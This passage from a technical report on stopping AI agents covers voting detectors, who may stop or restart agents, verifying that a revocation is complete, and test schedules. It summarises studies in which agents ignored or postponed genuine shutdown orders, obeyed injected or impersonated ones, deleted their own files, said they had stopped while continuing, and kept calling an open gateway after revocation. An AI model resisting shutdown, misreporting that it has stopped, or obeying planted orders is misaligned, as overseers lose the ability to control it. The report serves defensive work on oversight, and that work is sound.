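| Two of three | 2.8% | 1.8 |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.03 |

Two-out-of-three voting misses fewer faults and causes fewer spurious trips than a single detector. It misses more faults than a system that any one of three detectors can trip, but it causes far fewer spurious trips.

Voting helps less if the detectors share a weakness. Suppose all three read the same gateway log, and a broken log makes them all miss the same 3 percent of faults. If each detector misses 10 percent overall, the vote now misses 4.4 percent. Three copies of the same language model would probably have far more misses in common.

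Voting works best when the detectors measure the same thing, but a payment limit, a behavior monitor and a clerk measure different things and take very different amounts of time to do so.

| Trigger | Delay in the credit-note example | What it tends to miss | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment limit | 12.5 seconds | Slow or small faults | Large invoices and busy days |
| Behavior monitor | 60 seconds | Faults its rules don't describe | Ordinary work that resembles a fault |
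| Clerk | About 5 minutes | Anything on a screen nobody is watching | Unfamiliar but legitimate payments |

If two of these had to agree, the stop would wait 60 seconds for the monitor, and the extra 47.5 seconds would cost $19,000. A fault that only the clerk could recognize would never trigger a stop. The company should let the payment limit and the clerk each stop payments alone, and use voting among several behavior monitors, whose main problem is false alarms.

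### A shutdown order from a stranger

If an agent obeys every stop request, anyone who can message it can interrupt the company's work. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email, a shell and accounts on the chat service Discord.

In one test, a researcher changed their display name to match an agent's owner's. In the channel where the researcher had already made suspicious requests, the agent checked the account's permanent ID and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of those requests and accepted the name. According to the paper's summary, the agent then complied with a shutdown order, though a figure caption mentions only that it began preparing a shutdown. The researcher also got it to delete its memory and configuration files and reassign administrator access.

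Someone may not need to impersonate anyone to persuade an agent to agree to stop, but the agent can agree without having any means of stopping. In another test, an agent published a researcher's name without consent, and the researcher kept rejecting its apologies until it agreed to leave the server. The agent said more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it kept replying.

Training models to distrust stop orders would create the opposite problem. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded agent sessions and counted how often seven models kept working, postponed the stop or refused. In some runs, the model could use conventional software to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. In a separate test without signatures, they hid a false shutdown order in files and query results that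 the agent read. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Didn't comply, no signature check | Didn't comply, check available | Obeyed the hidden order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
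| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that obeyed genuine stop orders most reliably were often also the easiest to stop with a false one. Compliance was much higher for most models with the signature check, but those runs also included a reminder to use it and tested more points in each session, so the two columns are not perfectly comparable. The columns also don't show how many false orders a check would block.

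Some models kept working after the software confirmed that the shutdown order was genuine. In recorded developer sessions, models failed to comply 1.4 percent of the time, and 61 percent of those failures came after this confirmation. When a shutdown order cited a nearly exhausted token budget, Kimi responded by rushing to finish the fix.

A small program outside the agent, not the model, should check the login and role of whoever sends a stop order and then close the tool gateway. Each order should name the work it covers and carry a unique number and an expiry time, so that nobody can copy and reuse an old one.

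### Who may stop and who may restart

Authentication takes time and can fail, and rejecting a valid stop order can cost far more than accepting a false one. If a fault costs the company $400 a second, a minute spent resetting a password costs $24,000. A clerk who is already signed in to the ledger should be able to stop invoice payments without logging in again. A stop that affects every department justifies a stronger check, as long as the check doesn't depend on an identity provider that the agents can overload.

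The accounts-payable company might divide authority like this:

| Who or what | May stop | May restart |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limit | All invoice payments | No |
| Behavior monitor | One job | No |
| Any accounts clerk | All work under the invoice grant | No |
| Security staff on duty | Every agent | No |
| Finance manager and a second person | All work under the invoice grant | Yes |
| An agent | Its own job | No |

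The clerk can stop the agent without a manager's approval, because the manager may be in a meeting. Restarting it requires two people, because a mistaken restart brings the danger back, while a delay usually only wastes time.

The rule in the last row prevents someone else from sending a stop order through an agent. In a third test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded an agent to adopt rules stored in a document the researcher could edit. After the researcher added instructions to the document, the agent tried to shut down other agents.

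### Who stopped AI systems in 1,400 incidents

The incident study by Perez also shows who has stopped harmful AI systems. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents without seeing each other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop.

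Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental. A stop occurred in 241 of the remaining 1,213. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies acted in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system worked in only 32. Most recorded stops therefore depended on an organization with the authority to act, and many of those decisions would be far too slow for an agent that makes 20 calls a second.

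Among all incidents where a stop was possible but absent, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. Agentic systems showed the opposite pattern, with 30 incidents out of only 35 lacking the technology. Of those 30, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so this is weak evidence about agents in offices.

The coding is also uncertain. The two models' codes for what stopped the system matched in about 80 percent of incidents, but their codes for whether a stop was possible matched in only about 60 percent. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases where the codes had matched and changed the coding of five.

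### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, address stopping a running system. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident with measures that include suspending the system, and government agencies may also order a suspension. None of the forty fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume.

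The "stop button" clause quoted earlier is in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The provider of a high-risk system must build in the means of stopping it and describe the oversight measures in the instructions. The company that uses the system assigns the people who oversee it, and another article requires the company to suspend use in some circumstances. No public authority has the power to operate the stop itself.

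These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably falls outside both groups, so its owner will get little help from Article 14 in deciding who may stop it.

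## How can an operator tell that a stop is complete?

When someone deletes a Google API key, a credential that lets a program use Google's services, the console hides the key and displays a message that it can no longer be used. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports a test of that message for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials, Leon deleted a key and kept sending three to five requests a second with it. Some of Google's servers accepted the key for almost 8 minutes in the shortest trial and almost 23 in the longest, with a median of about 16. Google first closed Leon's report as "won't fix" but reopened it in May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

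A few test requests would not have reliably shown that the deleted key still worked. One minute after deletion, 79 percent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 percent in another. At 5 percent, someone who sent 20 requests to random servers would have a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing them all refused, and might wrongly conclude that the key no longer worked.

An administrator at the accounts-payable company could be misled in the same way. The identity provider's console may show the subagents' permission as "revoked" because the provider has changed its own records. But a tool gateway in front of the payment queue may still hold a saved copy of that permission.

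Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant relied on a similar indicator in March 1979. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure and then failed to close. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the control-room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators believed the valve had closed and did not heed other signs, and the reactor lost coolant for more than two hours. Afterwards, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, called for plants to show the valve's actual position in the control room.

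### Six stages between the order and the result

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages. In the paper's design, the issuer sends a signed notice to one or more receivers, which are programs that store notices and pass them on to the gateways.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The notice never leaves |
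| C1 | The sending program has queued the notice | The network is down |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | The receiver loses it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the notice | The receiver fails to pass it on |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun refusing the permission and sent a receipt | An effect still gets through |
| C5 | No effect has followed through those gateways during a set period | A call comes later, or by a route nobody listed |

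They then define completion as

complete = C0 and, for every listed gateway, C4 and C5

The definition leaves out the middle stages, which are still useful for finding where a notice got stuck.

Common delivery methods make it easy to mistake C2 or C3 for a complete stop. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues) sets out the standard that Liu and colleagues used for delivery. Under this standard, a receiver stores a valid notice and acknowledges it immediately, before doing anything else with it. The receiver may ignore notices that aren't relevant to it, and the sender might not resend a notice once the receiver has acknowledged it. The acknowledgment therefore gives no information about the gateways.

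Network engineers faced this problem decades ago. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed the delivery of every message, but application developers found the confirmations of little use. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) explain in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that an application needs to know whether the target acted on the message, which only the target application can confirm.

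### Why the first four stages cannot settle it

Suppose the administrator revokes the invoice permission on Monday, restores it overnight, and revokes it again on Tuesday. On Monday, every gateway starts refusing the subagents' calls. On Tuesday, the link between the receiver and the payment gateway is down, so that gateway keeps its saved permission and a payment goes out.

On both days, the issuer records the revocation, the sender queues the notice, and the receiver acknowledges and stores it. A console that reads only these four facts has the same input on both days, so it must show the same message. If that message is "complete," it is wrong on Tuesday, and if it is "incomplete," the console can never confirm a good stop like Monday's. Liu and colleagues give this proof, which applies to any console, however well written.

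The console needs either evidence from the last two stages or a guarantee about how gateways behave. A lease can provide that guarantee. With the 41-second limit from the earlier example, the administrator can stop the heartbeats and wait 41 seconds without receipts, provided that every gateway checks heartbeats.

### One blocked handoff

Liu and colleagues set up 16 cloud machines to measure the effect of a missing handoff. Eight were tool gateways, and the others included two receivers, a file store, a database and Keycloak, an open-source identity server that issued the revocations. Receiver A served four gateways and receiver B served the other four.

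Each test block ran the same 225 calls through the gateways in three phases. In the normal phase, everything worked. In the fault phase, a network rule blocked only the traffic from receiver B to its gateways, so Keycloak could still reach the receiver and the calls could still reach the file store and database. In the recovery phase, the researchers removed the rule and waited for the missing receipts. They counted effects by inspecting the file store and database rather than relying on the gateways' replies.

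| Phase | Receiver B | Receipts from B's gateways | Calls that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Acknowledged and stored the notice | 4 | 0 of 225 |
| Fault | Acknowledged and stored the notice | 0 | 112 of 225 |
| Recovery | Still held the notice | 4 | 0 of 225 |

All 30 blocks gave these numbers, and so did 30 more on a second set of machines. The normal phase shows that the gateways could refuse the calls, and the fault phase shows that the calls could take effect if they got through. Since only the handoff changed between phases, the fault must lie between the receiver and its gateways.

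The 112 calls that went through were 49.78 percent of the total because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to receiver B's gateways before the test. If the fault had cut off one gateway instead of four, about 28 calls, or 12 percent, would have gone through. The percentage is therefore not an estimate of how often revocations fail, and the experiment does not show how often such faults occur in real companies. Liu and colleagues wrote the receivers and gateways themselves, but the same gap appeared when they used Open Policy Agent, a separately developed policy engine, on a single machine.

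In another test, the receiver polled Keycloak for waiting notices, and the gateways refused all 225 calls after the poll. But polling cannot recover a notice that the receiver has already acknowledged, because Keycloak no longer lists it as waiting. A company should therefore keep resending a revocation until it has the gateways' receipts, even if the receiver has acknowledged it.

### What a live agent did with the gap

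The 225 calls followed a script, but a real agent can change its plan after a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran an existing agent from MCPMark, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, with the model GPT-4.1 mini. They chose ten tasks that involve files or databases and ran each twice under each condition. As soon as the agent's first tool call finished, they revoked its permission. They withheld the result of that call until the receivers had verified the notice.

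| | Normal delivery | Blocked handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one later call | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Later calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

The agent usually gave up soon after a refusal. In the runs where it made any later calls, it averaged fewer than two. With the handoff blocked, it averaged 19 calls. The two totals therefore describe different behavior after the revocation and don't give a failure rate. The 145 effects came from 16 of the 20 runs, so an open gateway doesn't always lead to damage.

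An agent's inactivity is not evidence that a stop has worked. Three runs under normal delivery and two under the fault ended without another call. An operator who watched only the agent's activity would have seen no difference between the two conditions, although the gateways were open in one of them.

This is a small test with an old model, and the agent completed only 4 of 60 tasks correctly, including those it ran without any revocation. The test shows that an agent will use a gateway left open by mistake, but it is weak evidence of how much harm a capable agent would do there.

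### Two results that went against the researchers

Liu and colleagues had hoped to show that extra delivery routes make revocation dependable with reasonable overhead. They simulated ten methods on 1,000 gateways and set limits in advance on stale calls, lost work, missing records and network traffic. One method pushed each notice directly and added an independent repair route. They compared it with gateways that regularly read a signed log of revocations.

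| Share of gateways cut off from the main route | Method | Calls after revocation, per gateway | Messages per gateway | Within all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Push and repair | 0.9 | 8.0 | Yes |
| 20% | Reading a log | 50.5 | 6.0 | Yes |
| 50% | Push and repair | 1.7 | 9.5 | No |
| 50% | Reading a log | 50.5 | 6.0 | Yes |

Push and repair let through far fewer calls in both cases, but exceeded the limit of 8.1 messages at 50 percent. An extra message or two per gateway is trivial for the accounts-payable company, which has only a handful of gateways, so push and repair is probably worth having there. The extra messages matter more to a cloud platform with thousands of gateways. The other methods failed at least one limit even at 20 percent, including a model of Deochake's heartbeats, which failed partly because a lapsed heartbeat leaves no record that a gateway applied the revocation.

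The researchers also expected a schedule weighted by risk to reduce harm by at least 30 percent compared with a uniform one. Across 204 runs of MCPMark tasks, it did slightly worse, though the margin of error included a small benefit. The paper therefore gives a company no reason to build a risk-ranking system for revocations.

### What existing standards count as success

A company rarely designs its own revocation messages, so its console will probably show the reply a standard defines. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) specify the usual way for a program to cancel a token in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*. They acknowledge that the cancellation may reach some servers later than others. The issuer also sends the same success reply when the token in the request is invalid, so an administrator who pastes in the wrong text will still see a success reply.

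*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a broader command for emergencies. A security tool sends it to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens, to revoke all of one user's tokens. The server must cancel the user's refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens, and must make the user log in again before it issues any more. Cancelling the access tokens is optional. Some are self-contained, meaning a service can check them without contacting the issuer, and the issuer may have no practical way to recall them.

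The server's success reply means only that revocation has begun. Parecki describes an optional second message, which the server sends once it has revoked all the user's tokens and enforced the new login. This is an improvement because an incident tool can wait for the second message before it reports success. But the issuer sends that message without collecting receipts from gateways or checking for effects.

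| Reply | What it confirms |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 token revocation, success | The issuer has cancelled the token, or the token was already invalid |
| Push delivery, success | The receiver has accepted the notice |
| Global Token Revocation, first reply | Revocation has begun |
| Global Token Revocation, optional notice | The issuer has revoked the user's tokens and requires a new login |
| Six-stage contract, complete | Every listed gateway refuses, and no effect appeared during the set period |

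Parecki designed the proposal for people's accounts. If the subagents run under a clerk's account, the command also logs out the clerk, perhaps while the clerk is trying to contain the incident, so the agents need their own accounts. Vendors may not support the command, since Parecki's draft expired in August 2026 without any formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes such standards.

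### A completion screen for the accounts-payable company

The stop screen should list every place that can refuse the agents' work, with the evidence for each. Suppose the administrator revokes the invoice permission at 10:02:00 and looks at the screen three minutes later:

| Gateway | Receipt | Test call | Effects since the receipt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | 10:02:01 | Refused | None | Refusing, still watching |
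| Mail server | None | No answer | Not known | Unknown |
| Payment queue | 10:02:02 | Refused | None | Refusing, still watching |
| Release program | 10:02:02 | Refused | One payment at 10:02:40 | Failed |

A single "revoked" label would hide both problems. The mail server may be refusing every call or none. The release program made a payment after sending a receipt, perhaps because a second copy was still running with the old permission. A gateway that runs as several copies needs a separate row for each copy.

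The company should finalize the list of gateways before the stop, so that a gateway that doesn't reply still appears on the screen. A receipt should name the gateway, the permission and the revocation, and give the time the gateway began refusing requests.

The check for effects has to use another source, such as the bank's list of payments or the mail server's log of sent messages. The record of each effect also needs the number of the grant that authorized it. Otherwise, a payment that a clerk makes by hand looks like a failed stop.

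Test calls can show whether an agent that has gone quiet has also lost its access. The screen can send each gateway a call under the withdrawn permission and check whether the gateway refuses it. The test should resemble the calls that matter, because a gateway might refuse lookups and still allow payments. For payments, the test could be a one-cent transfer to the company's own account, which would do little harm if it went through.

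The watching period should be longer than the longest possible delay between an action and its effect. If the release program holds payments for 30 minutes, a ten-minute period would end before a newly queued payment could leave. Until the period ends, the screen should not show "complete" for any gateway.

Liu and colleagues built a program that applies these rules. Its verdicts resemble Zhu and Wang's three for quiescence, with a separate one for violations. A late receipt does not erase a violation, so the payment at 10:02:40 would stay on the screen until someone dealt with it. The program made no mistakes in eight test cases, only one of which was a complete stop. A rule that accepted the receiver's stored notice as completion was wrong in seven cases, and one that accepted gateway receipts alone was wrong in five. The researchers chose the cases to include the failures they had in mind,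 so the counts illustrate the mistakes but don't show how common they are. The program is also fast enough for an office, since it stored 10,000 observations one at a time in about ten seconds, and the eight subagents would need more than eight minutes to make that many calls.

Maintenance workers follow a similar routine before they reach into a machine. OSHA's *LOTO Tutorial*, a guide from the US workplace safety agency, has them find every device that isolates the machine from its energy, lock each one, release any stored energy, and verify the isolation. Push buttons don't count as isolating devices. For the accounts-payable company, the equivalent of stored energy is the payments already in the queue.

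### What the screen cannot show

As with Zhu and Wang's fences, every row can be green while a subagent keeps using a route that is missing from the list. Liu and colleagues therefore limit their verdict to the listed gateways, the registered calls and the watching period. The verdict also depends on the program receiving accurate records, so someone who can alter those records can produce a false "complete."

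The company can reduce the first risk by compiling the list from the credentials that the bank, the ledger and the mail server each have on record as accepted. Every one of those credentials should belong to a gateway on the screen. The check for effects should also cover all payments under the invoice grant, whichever route they took. A payment that matches no listed gateway then shows that one is missing from the list, though only after the money has left.

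### What to do while the answer is unknown

A nuclear plant needs a rule for what to do when operators can't confirm a valve's position. In one set of operating conditions published by the NRC, operators have 48 hours to restore a relief valve's position indicator. If they can't, they must shut the block valve, a second valve on the same line, without having to establish whether the relief valve is open.

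The accounts-payable company can do the same with the broad switches described earlier, on a much shorter deadline. If the push normally arrives in two seconds, the company should treat a gateway that has sent no receipt after ten seconds as open, and the service behind it should refuse all agents. Waiting another minute at an open payment gateway could cost $24,000 at the earlier loss rate, while an unnecessary hour-long block would interrupt $1,000 of other work. The block is cheaper if the chance that the gateway is open exceeds about 4 percent.

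For less dangerous tools, the company might either make the service check each call with the issuer until the receipt arrives or end only the affected jobs. Liu and colleagues mention both options but don't recommend one policy for every system, because the harm from lost work varies so much.

Sometimes the company has no second switch, as with a Google key. Leon advises treating deletion as a 30-minute operation and watching the key's usage throughout. Monitoring is difficult because Google's usage graph groups rejected requests from all deleted keys under one "unknown" label. A responder can still look for successful requests under the deleted key and, if the data is sensitive enough, switch off whatever the key gives access to.

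Staff should begin urgent recalls of money at once, but wait for the screen to show "complete" before they restart any agents or close the list of payments to recover. While a gateway's status is unknown, another wrong payment may still be on its way.

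## How often must a shutdown path be tested, and what can the tests show?

A stop screen becomes useful once someone orders a stop. Until then, a gateway that would ignore a revocation passes legitimate calls just as a working one does, so the company has no reason to suspect a fault unless it tests for one.

### Why faults stay hidden

Suppliers complain within days if the release program stops paying them, but nobody complains if a permissions change disconnects the stop button from the program, because nobody has pressed the button. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Reliability and Safety Analysis* that such a fault can stay hidden until the next test or emergency.

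Better design exposes some of these faults. Engineers can keep a small signal running through a sensor's wiring, so that a broken wire shows up at once as a missing reading. Similarly, a regular message between the revocation service and each gateway would reveal a broken link within seconds. But only a stop, or a realistic test of one, can reveal a gateway that receives revocations correctly and then looks up the wrong grant number.

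### Half the fault rate times the test interval

Suppose the accounts-payable company's shutdown path develops one hidden fault every two years on average, and the company tests the path once a month. A fault is as likely to appear early in the month as late, so it stays hidden for half a month on average. The path is therefore broken for about half a month every two years, which means there is about a 2 percent chance that it will be broken when an emergency occurs at a random moment.

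The general formula comes from the same reasoning. If hidden faults arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance that the path has failed by time *t* after a successful test is

F(*t*) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*) ≈ λ*t*

Averaging this over the test interval τ gives the probability of failure on demand (PFD):

PFD ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λ*t* d*t* = λτ/2

| Test interval | λτ/2 | Without the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 25% | 21% |
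| Quarterly | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Monthly | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Weekly | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Daily | 0.07% | 0.07% |

The approximation works well when λτ, the expected number of faults between tests, is below about 0.1. Above that, it overstates the risk, which is safer than understating it.

The fault rate has to include every component in the path. If a stop required the monitor, the stop button and all three gateways to work, and each developed a hidden fault once every two years on average, a path tested monthly would have about a 10 percent chance of failing when needed.

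The formula also assumes that the company repairs a fault as soon as it finds one. If each repair took a day, the path would be unavailable for another 0.14 percent of the time, twice the downtime that daily testing leaves undetected. The company can avoid this added risk by pausing the agents during the repair. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* counts known downtime only if the equipment keeps running.

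### When a test misses some faults

So far, every test finds every fault. Suppose instead that the company's weekly test revokes one token and checks that the payment gateway refuses it. This finds 80 percent of hidden faults, and the rest stay hidden until a full test once a year:

PFD ≈ 0.8 × λ × (1 week)/2 + 0.2 × λ × (1 year)/2 = 0.4% + 5.0% = 5.4%

More than 90 percent of the risk now comes from faults that the weekly test misses. Running it daily would reduce the total only to 5.1 percent, while running the full test quarterly would reduce it to 1.6 percent.

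Even a full test can miss something. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, describe a Norwegian method that adds two terms to the calculation:

total unavailability = PFD + downtime for testing and repair + probability of a test-independent failure

The last term covers failures that no test in the program would reveal. If these failures would prevent 1 percent of real stops, the total cannot fall below 1 percent, however often the company tests.

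The downtime term can also be large. If a daily test takes the real stop out of service for ten minutes, the stop is unavailable for 0.7 percent of the day, ten times the 0.07 percent that daily testing was supposed to achieve. The test should therefore leave the stop working for the real agents.

### The safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the most demanding. Lundteigen gives the ranges:

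| Level | Needed less than once a year: chance of failure on demand | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Complete monthly tests would meet the numerical requirement for level 1 on the company's path, weekly tests for level 2 and daily tests for level 3. Each level also sets requirements for the design, the programming and the working procedures, so a company cannot reach a level just by testing more often. The current edition of the standard, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions, so a stop that relies on a language model to detect the problem could not qualify for any level. If the stop relies on a clerk who misses one demand in ten, those misses alone account for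 all the failures that level 1 allows.

The second measure matters when real stops come more often than tests. Suppose the company stops some agent every week and tests the path monthly. Multiplying 52 stops by 2.1 percent gives about one failed stop a year. That estimate is too high, because the path develops a fault only once every two years on average, and the company repairs the fault after the first failed stop reveals it. Most faults are now found during a real stop instead of a test, so the number of failed stops depends mainly on how often faults occur.

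Half a fault a year is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, nearly six times the level 1 maximum. A company that tests daily and stops agents weekly could still use λτ/2 as an estimate, because the tests would find most faults before a real stop did. It could not use that figure to claim a level.

### Software faults come from design and change

The formula suits a valve that slowly corrodes, but a revocation command fails because someone wrote it wrongly or something around it changed, not because it wears out.

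Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries web traffic for other companies' sites, describes a failure involving the kill switch it uses to turn off misbehaving firewall rules. Engineers had used the switch successfully several times. On 5 December 2025, they followed their standard procedure to turn off a rule that ran another set of rules. Nobody had used the switch on that kind of rule before. The switch skipped the rule correctly, but later code looked for the missing results and crashed. For about 25 minutes, errors affected customers who accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic. The mistake had been in the code for years.

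Each earlier use of the switch was in effect a successful test, and a thousand more on ordinary rules would also have succeeded without revealing the fault. Testing every kind of rule would have revealed it. For the accounts-payable company, the equivalent is testing the stop on an agent making simple calls, a subagent that has started its own subagents, a scheduled job and a half-finished payment.

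Gradual rollouts have the same weakness. *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Google's report on a large outage in June 2025. Google had installed new code region by region from 29 May, with a "red-button" to turn it off. The faulty part never ran during the rollout because it needed a policy change to trigger it. That change came on 12 June (Willison, 2025, quoting the same report).

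Test results also go out of date sooner when a system changes often. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, an account of its reliability work after outages, mentions one system whose deployment process ran more than 50 times in seven days. At 50 deployments a week, if one in 1,000 broke the stop, a stop tested weekly would have about a 2.5 percent chance of failing when needed (50 × 0.001 ÷ 2). A company should therefore test the stop after each change to the gateway, the identity provider or the harness, preferably before the change goes live.

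Records from other users don't help much either. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from Exida, a certification company, that a device needs 30 million hours of use across at least ten applications before its field record counts as proof. Lundteigen also warns that an upgrade can invalidate the record. A gateway updated every week would need nearly 180,000 installations to collect 30 million hours before its next update.

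### Conditions that no test has created

An agent can also expose the shutdown path to conditions its designers never tried. Yu and colleagues argue that loops like those they observed appear only when a model acts on the results of its own calls over many turns. A test that sends one scripted call and checks for a refusal would not reproduce the load from eight subagents stuck in such loops.

Process plants have a similar testing gap. Lundteigen notes that technicians can test each shutdown valve separately but may be unable to test a shutdown of the whole plant. The valves may share a hydraulic supply that can close any one valve but not all of them together. For agents, a shared identity provider could fail in a similar way when flooded with token requests.

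### Why the formula is still useful

The percentages assume a constant fault rate, which software may not have, so any single figure, such as the 0.07 percent for daily tests, can give false confidence. Safety engineers face the same problem with hardware. Lundteigen expects faults of design, installation and use to contribute more than random breakdown to the failures that plants experience. Engineers still count most of these faults in the failure rate, because maintenance staff often repair a fault without removing its cause, so it comes back at unpredictable times.

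The formula is also more reliable for comparisons than for absolute figures. Testing twice as often halves the time that a detectable fault stays hidden, whatever the fault rate. The calculation with incomplete tests shows that improving a test can help more than running it more often, and that conclusion would hold even if the assumed fault rate were badly wrong.

For a first schedule, a company can turn the formula around:

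test interval = 2 × target PFD ÷ fault rate

With a target of 1 percent and half a fault a year, this gives about 15 days.

### What a clean record proves

A company might prefer to avoid assumptions about fault rates and simply count successful tests. If the stop fails once in 1,000 demands, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is 0.999ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is lower than that, the company needs this chance to be 5 percent or less:

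0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Tests without a failure | Time at one test a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 10 | 29 | 1 month |
| Fails less than once in 100 | 299 | 10 months |
| Fails less than once in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 years |

A year of successful weekly tests supports only a claim of less than about one failure in 18.

The tests must also represent real emergencies. Three thousand revocations of one idle agent on a quiet network show that this operation works, but they give little information about a stop under full load with a gateway unavailable. If the company changes the software partway through testing, the earlier tests count only to the extent that the change could not have affected the stop. This is another reason to keep the gateway's code small and change it rarely.

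Software can be tested faster than a valve. At two minutes a test, a company running ten copies of the system at once could complete 3,000 tests in ten hours. But the copies would share the same mistakes, and none would have the live system's accounts and network. These tests can find faults in timing or load, but they cannot prove that the live shutdown path fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

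### Partial tests and injected faults

Closing a shutdown valve completely may mean halting production, so plants often test it by moving it only part of the way, for example 20 percent of its travel. Lundteigen explains in the Norwegian lecture slides *Design og analyse funksjonell sikkerhet* that technicians can run this partial test more often than a full one because it does not disturb production. The partial test shows whether the valve is stuck, but not whether it would seal once closed.

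The software equivalent is to revoke a test agent's token and check that the gateway refuses its next call. This takes seconds, disturbs nobody and can run every day, but it doesn't test the clerk, the queue or performance under load.

Cloud engineers also use fault injection, in which they deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. They might block a network link, delay messages or shut down a server. Fault injection can show whether the stop still works when something else has failed, whereas a partial test checks one part while everything else is healthy. Liu and colleagues used this method when they blocked the handoff between a receiver and its gateways.

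### What companies have published

Few organizations publish tests of their agent shutdown paths, and no company appears to have published a timed drill on a live business system. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) is probably the closest. It describes building and testing a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval and a control that breaks repeated loops. The experiments show how to build these controls, but they come from one person's test code. The benchmarks by Biyani and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues measure whether a model complies when told to stop, which is the least dependable part of the path.

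A drill for stopping agents should include a test of the emergency login. Cloudflare uses its own security products to control access to its systems, so a network-wide outage could lock engineers out of the tools they need for repairs. According to the company, only a handful of people could previously use the emergency access routes. It built backup logins for 18 important services, practiced in small teams, and ran a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026. Automated checks keep the routes working, and the drills teach people to use them under pressure. Cloudflare's account gives no times or failure counts, and the drill did not involve stopping agents.

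Real emergencies add a little evidence. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown at OpenAI failed in September 2026 and a training run continued for two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI reports that in July the UK AI Security Institute stopped a set of evaluations and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detection. Two incidents are too few to estimate a failure rate, especially since failures attract more attention than successes. But they suggest that an untested shutdown path can take far longer than its designers expect, and the accounts-payable subagents would make 72,000 calls in an hour.

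### A drill for the accounts-payable company

The company can run its drill with a canary agent, which exists only for testing. The canary uses the same models, harness, gateways and identity provider as the real agents, and it gets real tokens from the live issuer. Its "suppliers" are bank accounts and mailboxes that the company owns, and each payment is for one cent.

1. Start a canary orchestrator and eight subagents under their own grant, and let them reach 20 calls a second. In some drills, raise the rate to the most that the services will accept.
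2. Put 40 payments in the queue, leave a few more on the message bus, and schedule a job for later in the day.
3. Cut one gateway off from the revocation service, choosing a different one each time. Don't tell the clerk which one.
4. Have a subagent pay a credit note as if it were an invoice, and start the clock. The clerk on duty should notice the payment and use the ordinary stop button.
5. Find the last effect in the records of the bank, the ledger and the mail server. The agents' own reports don't count.
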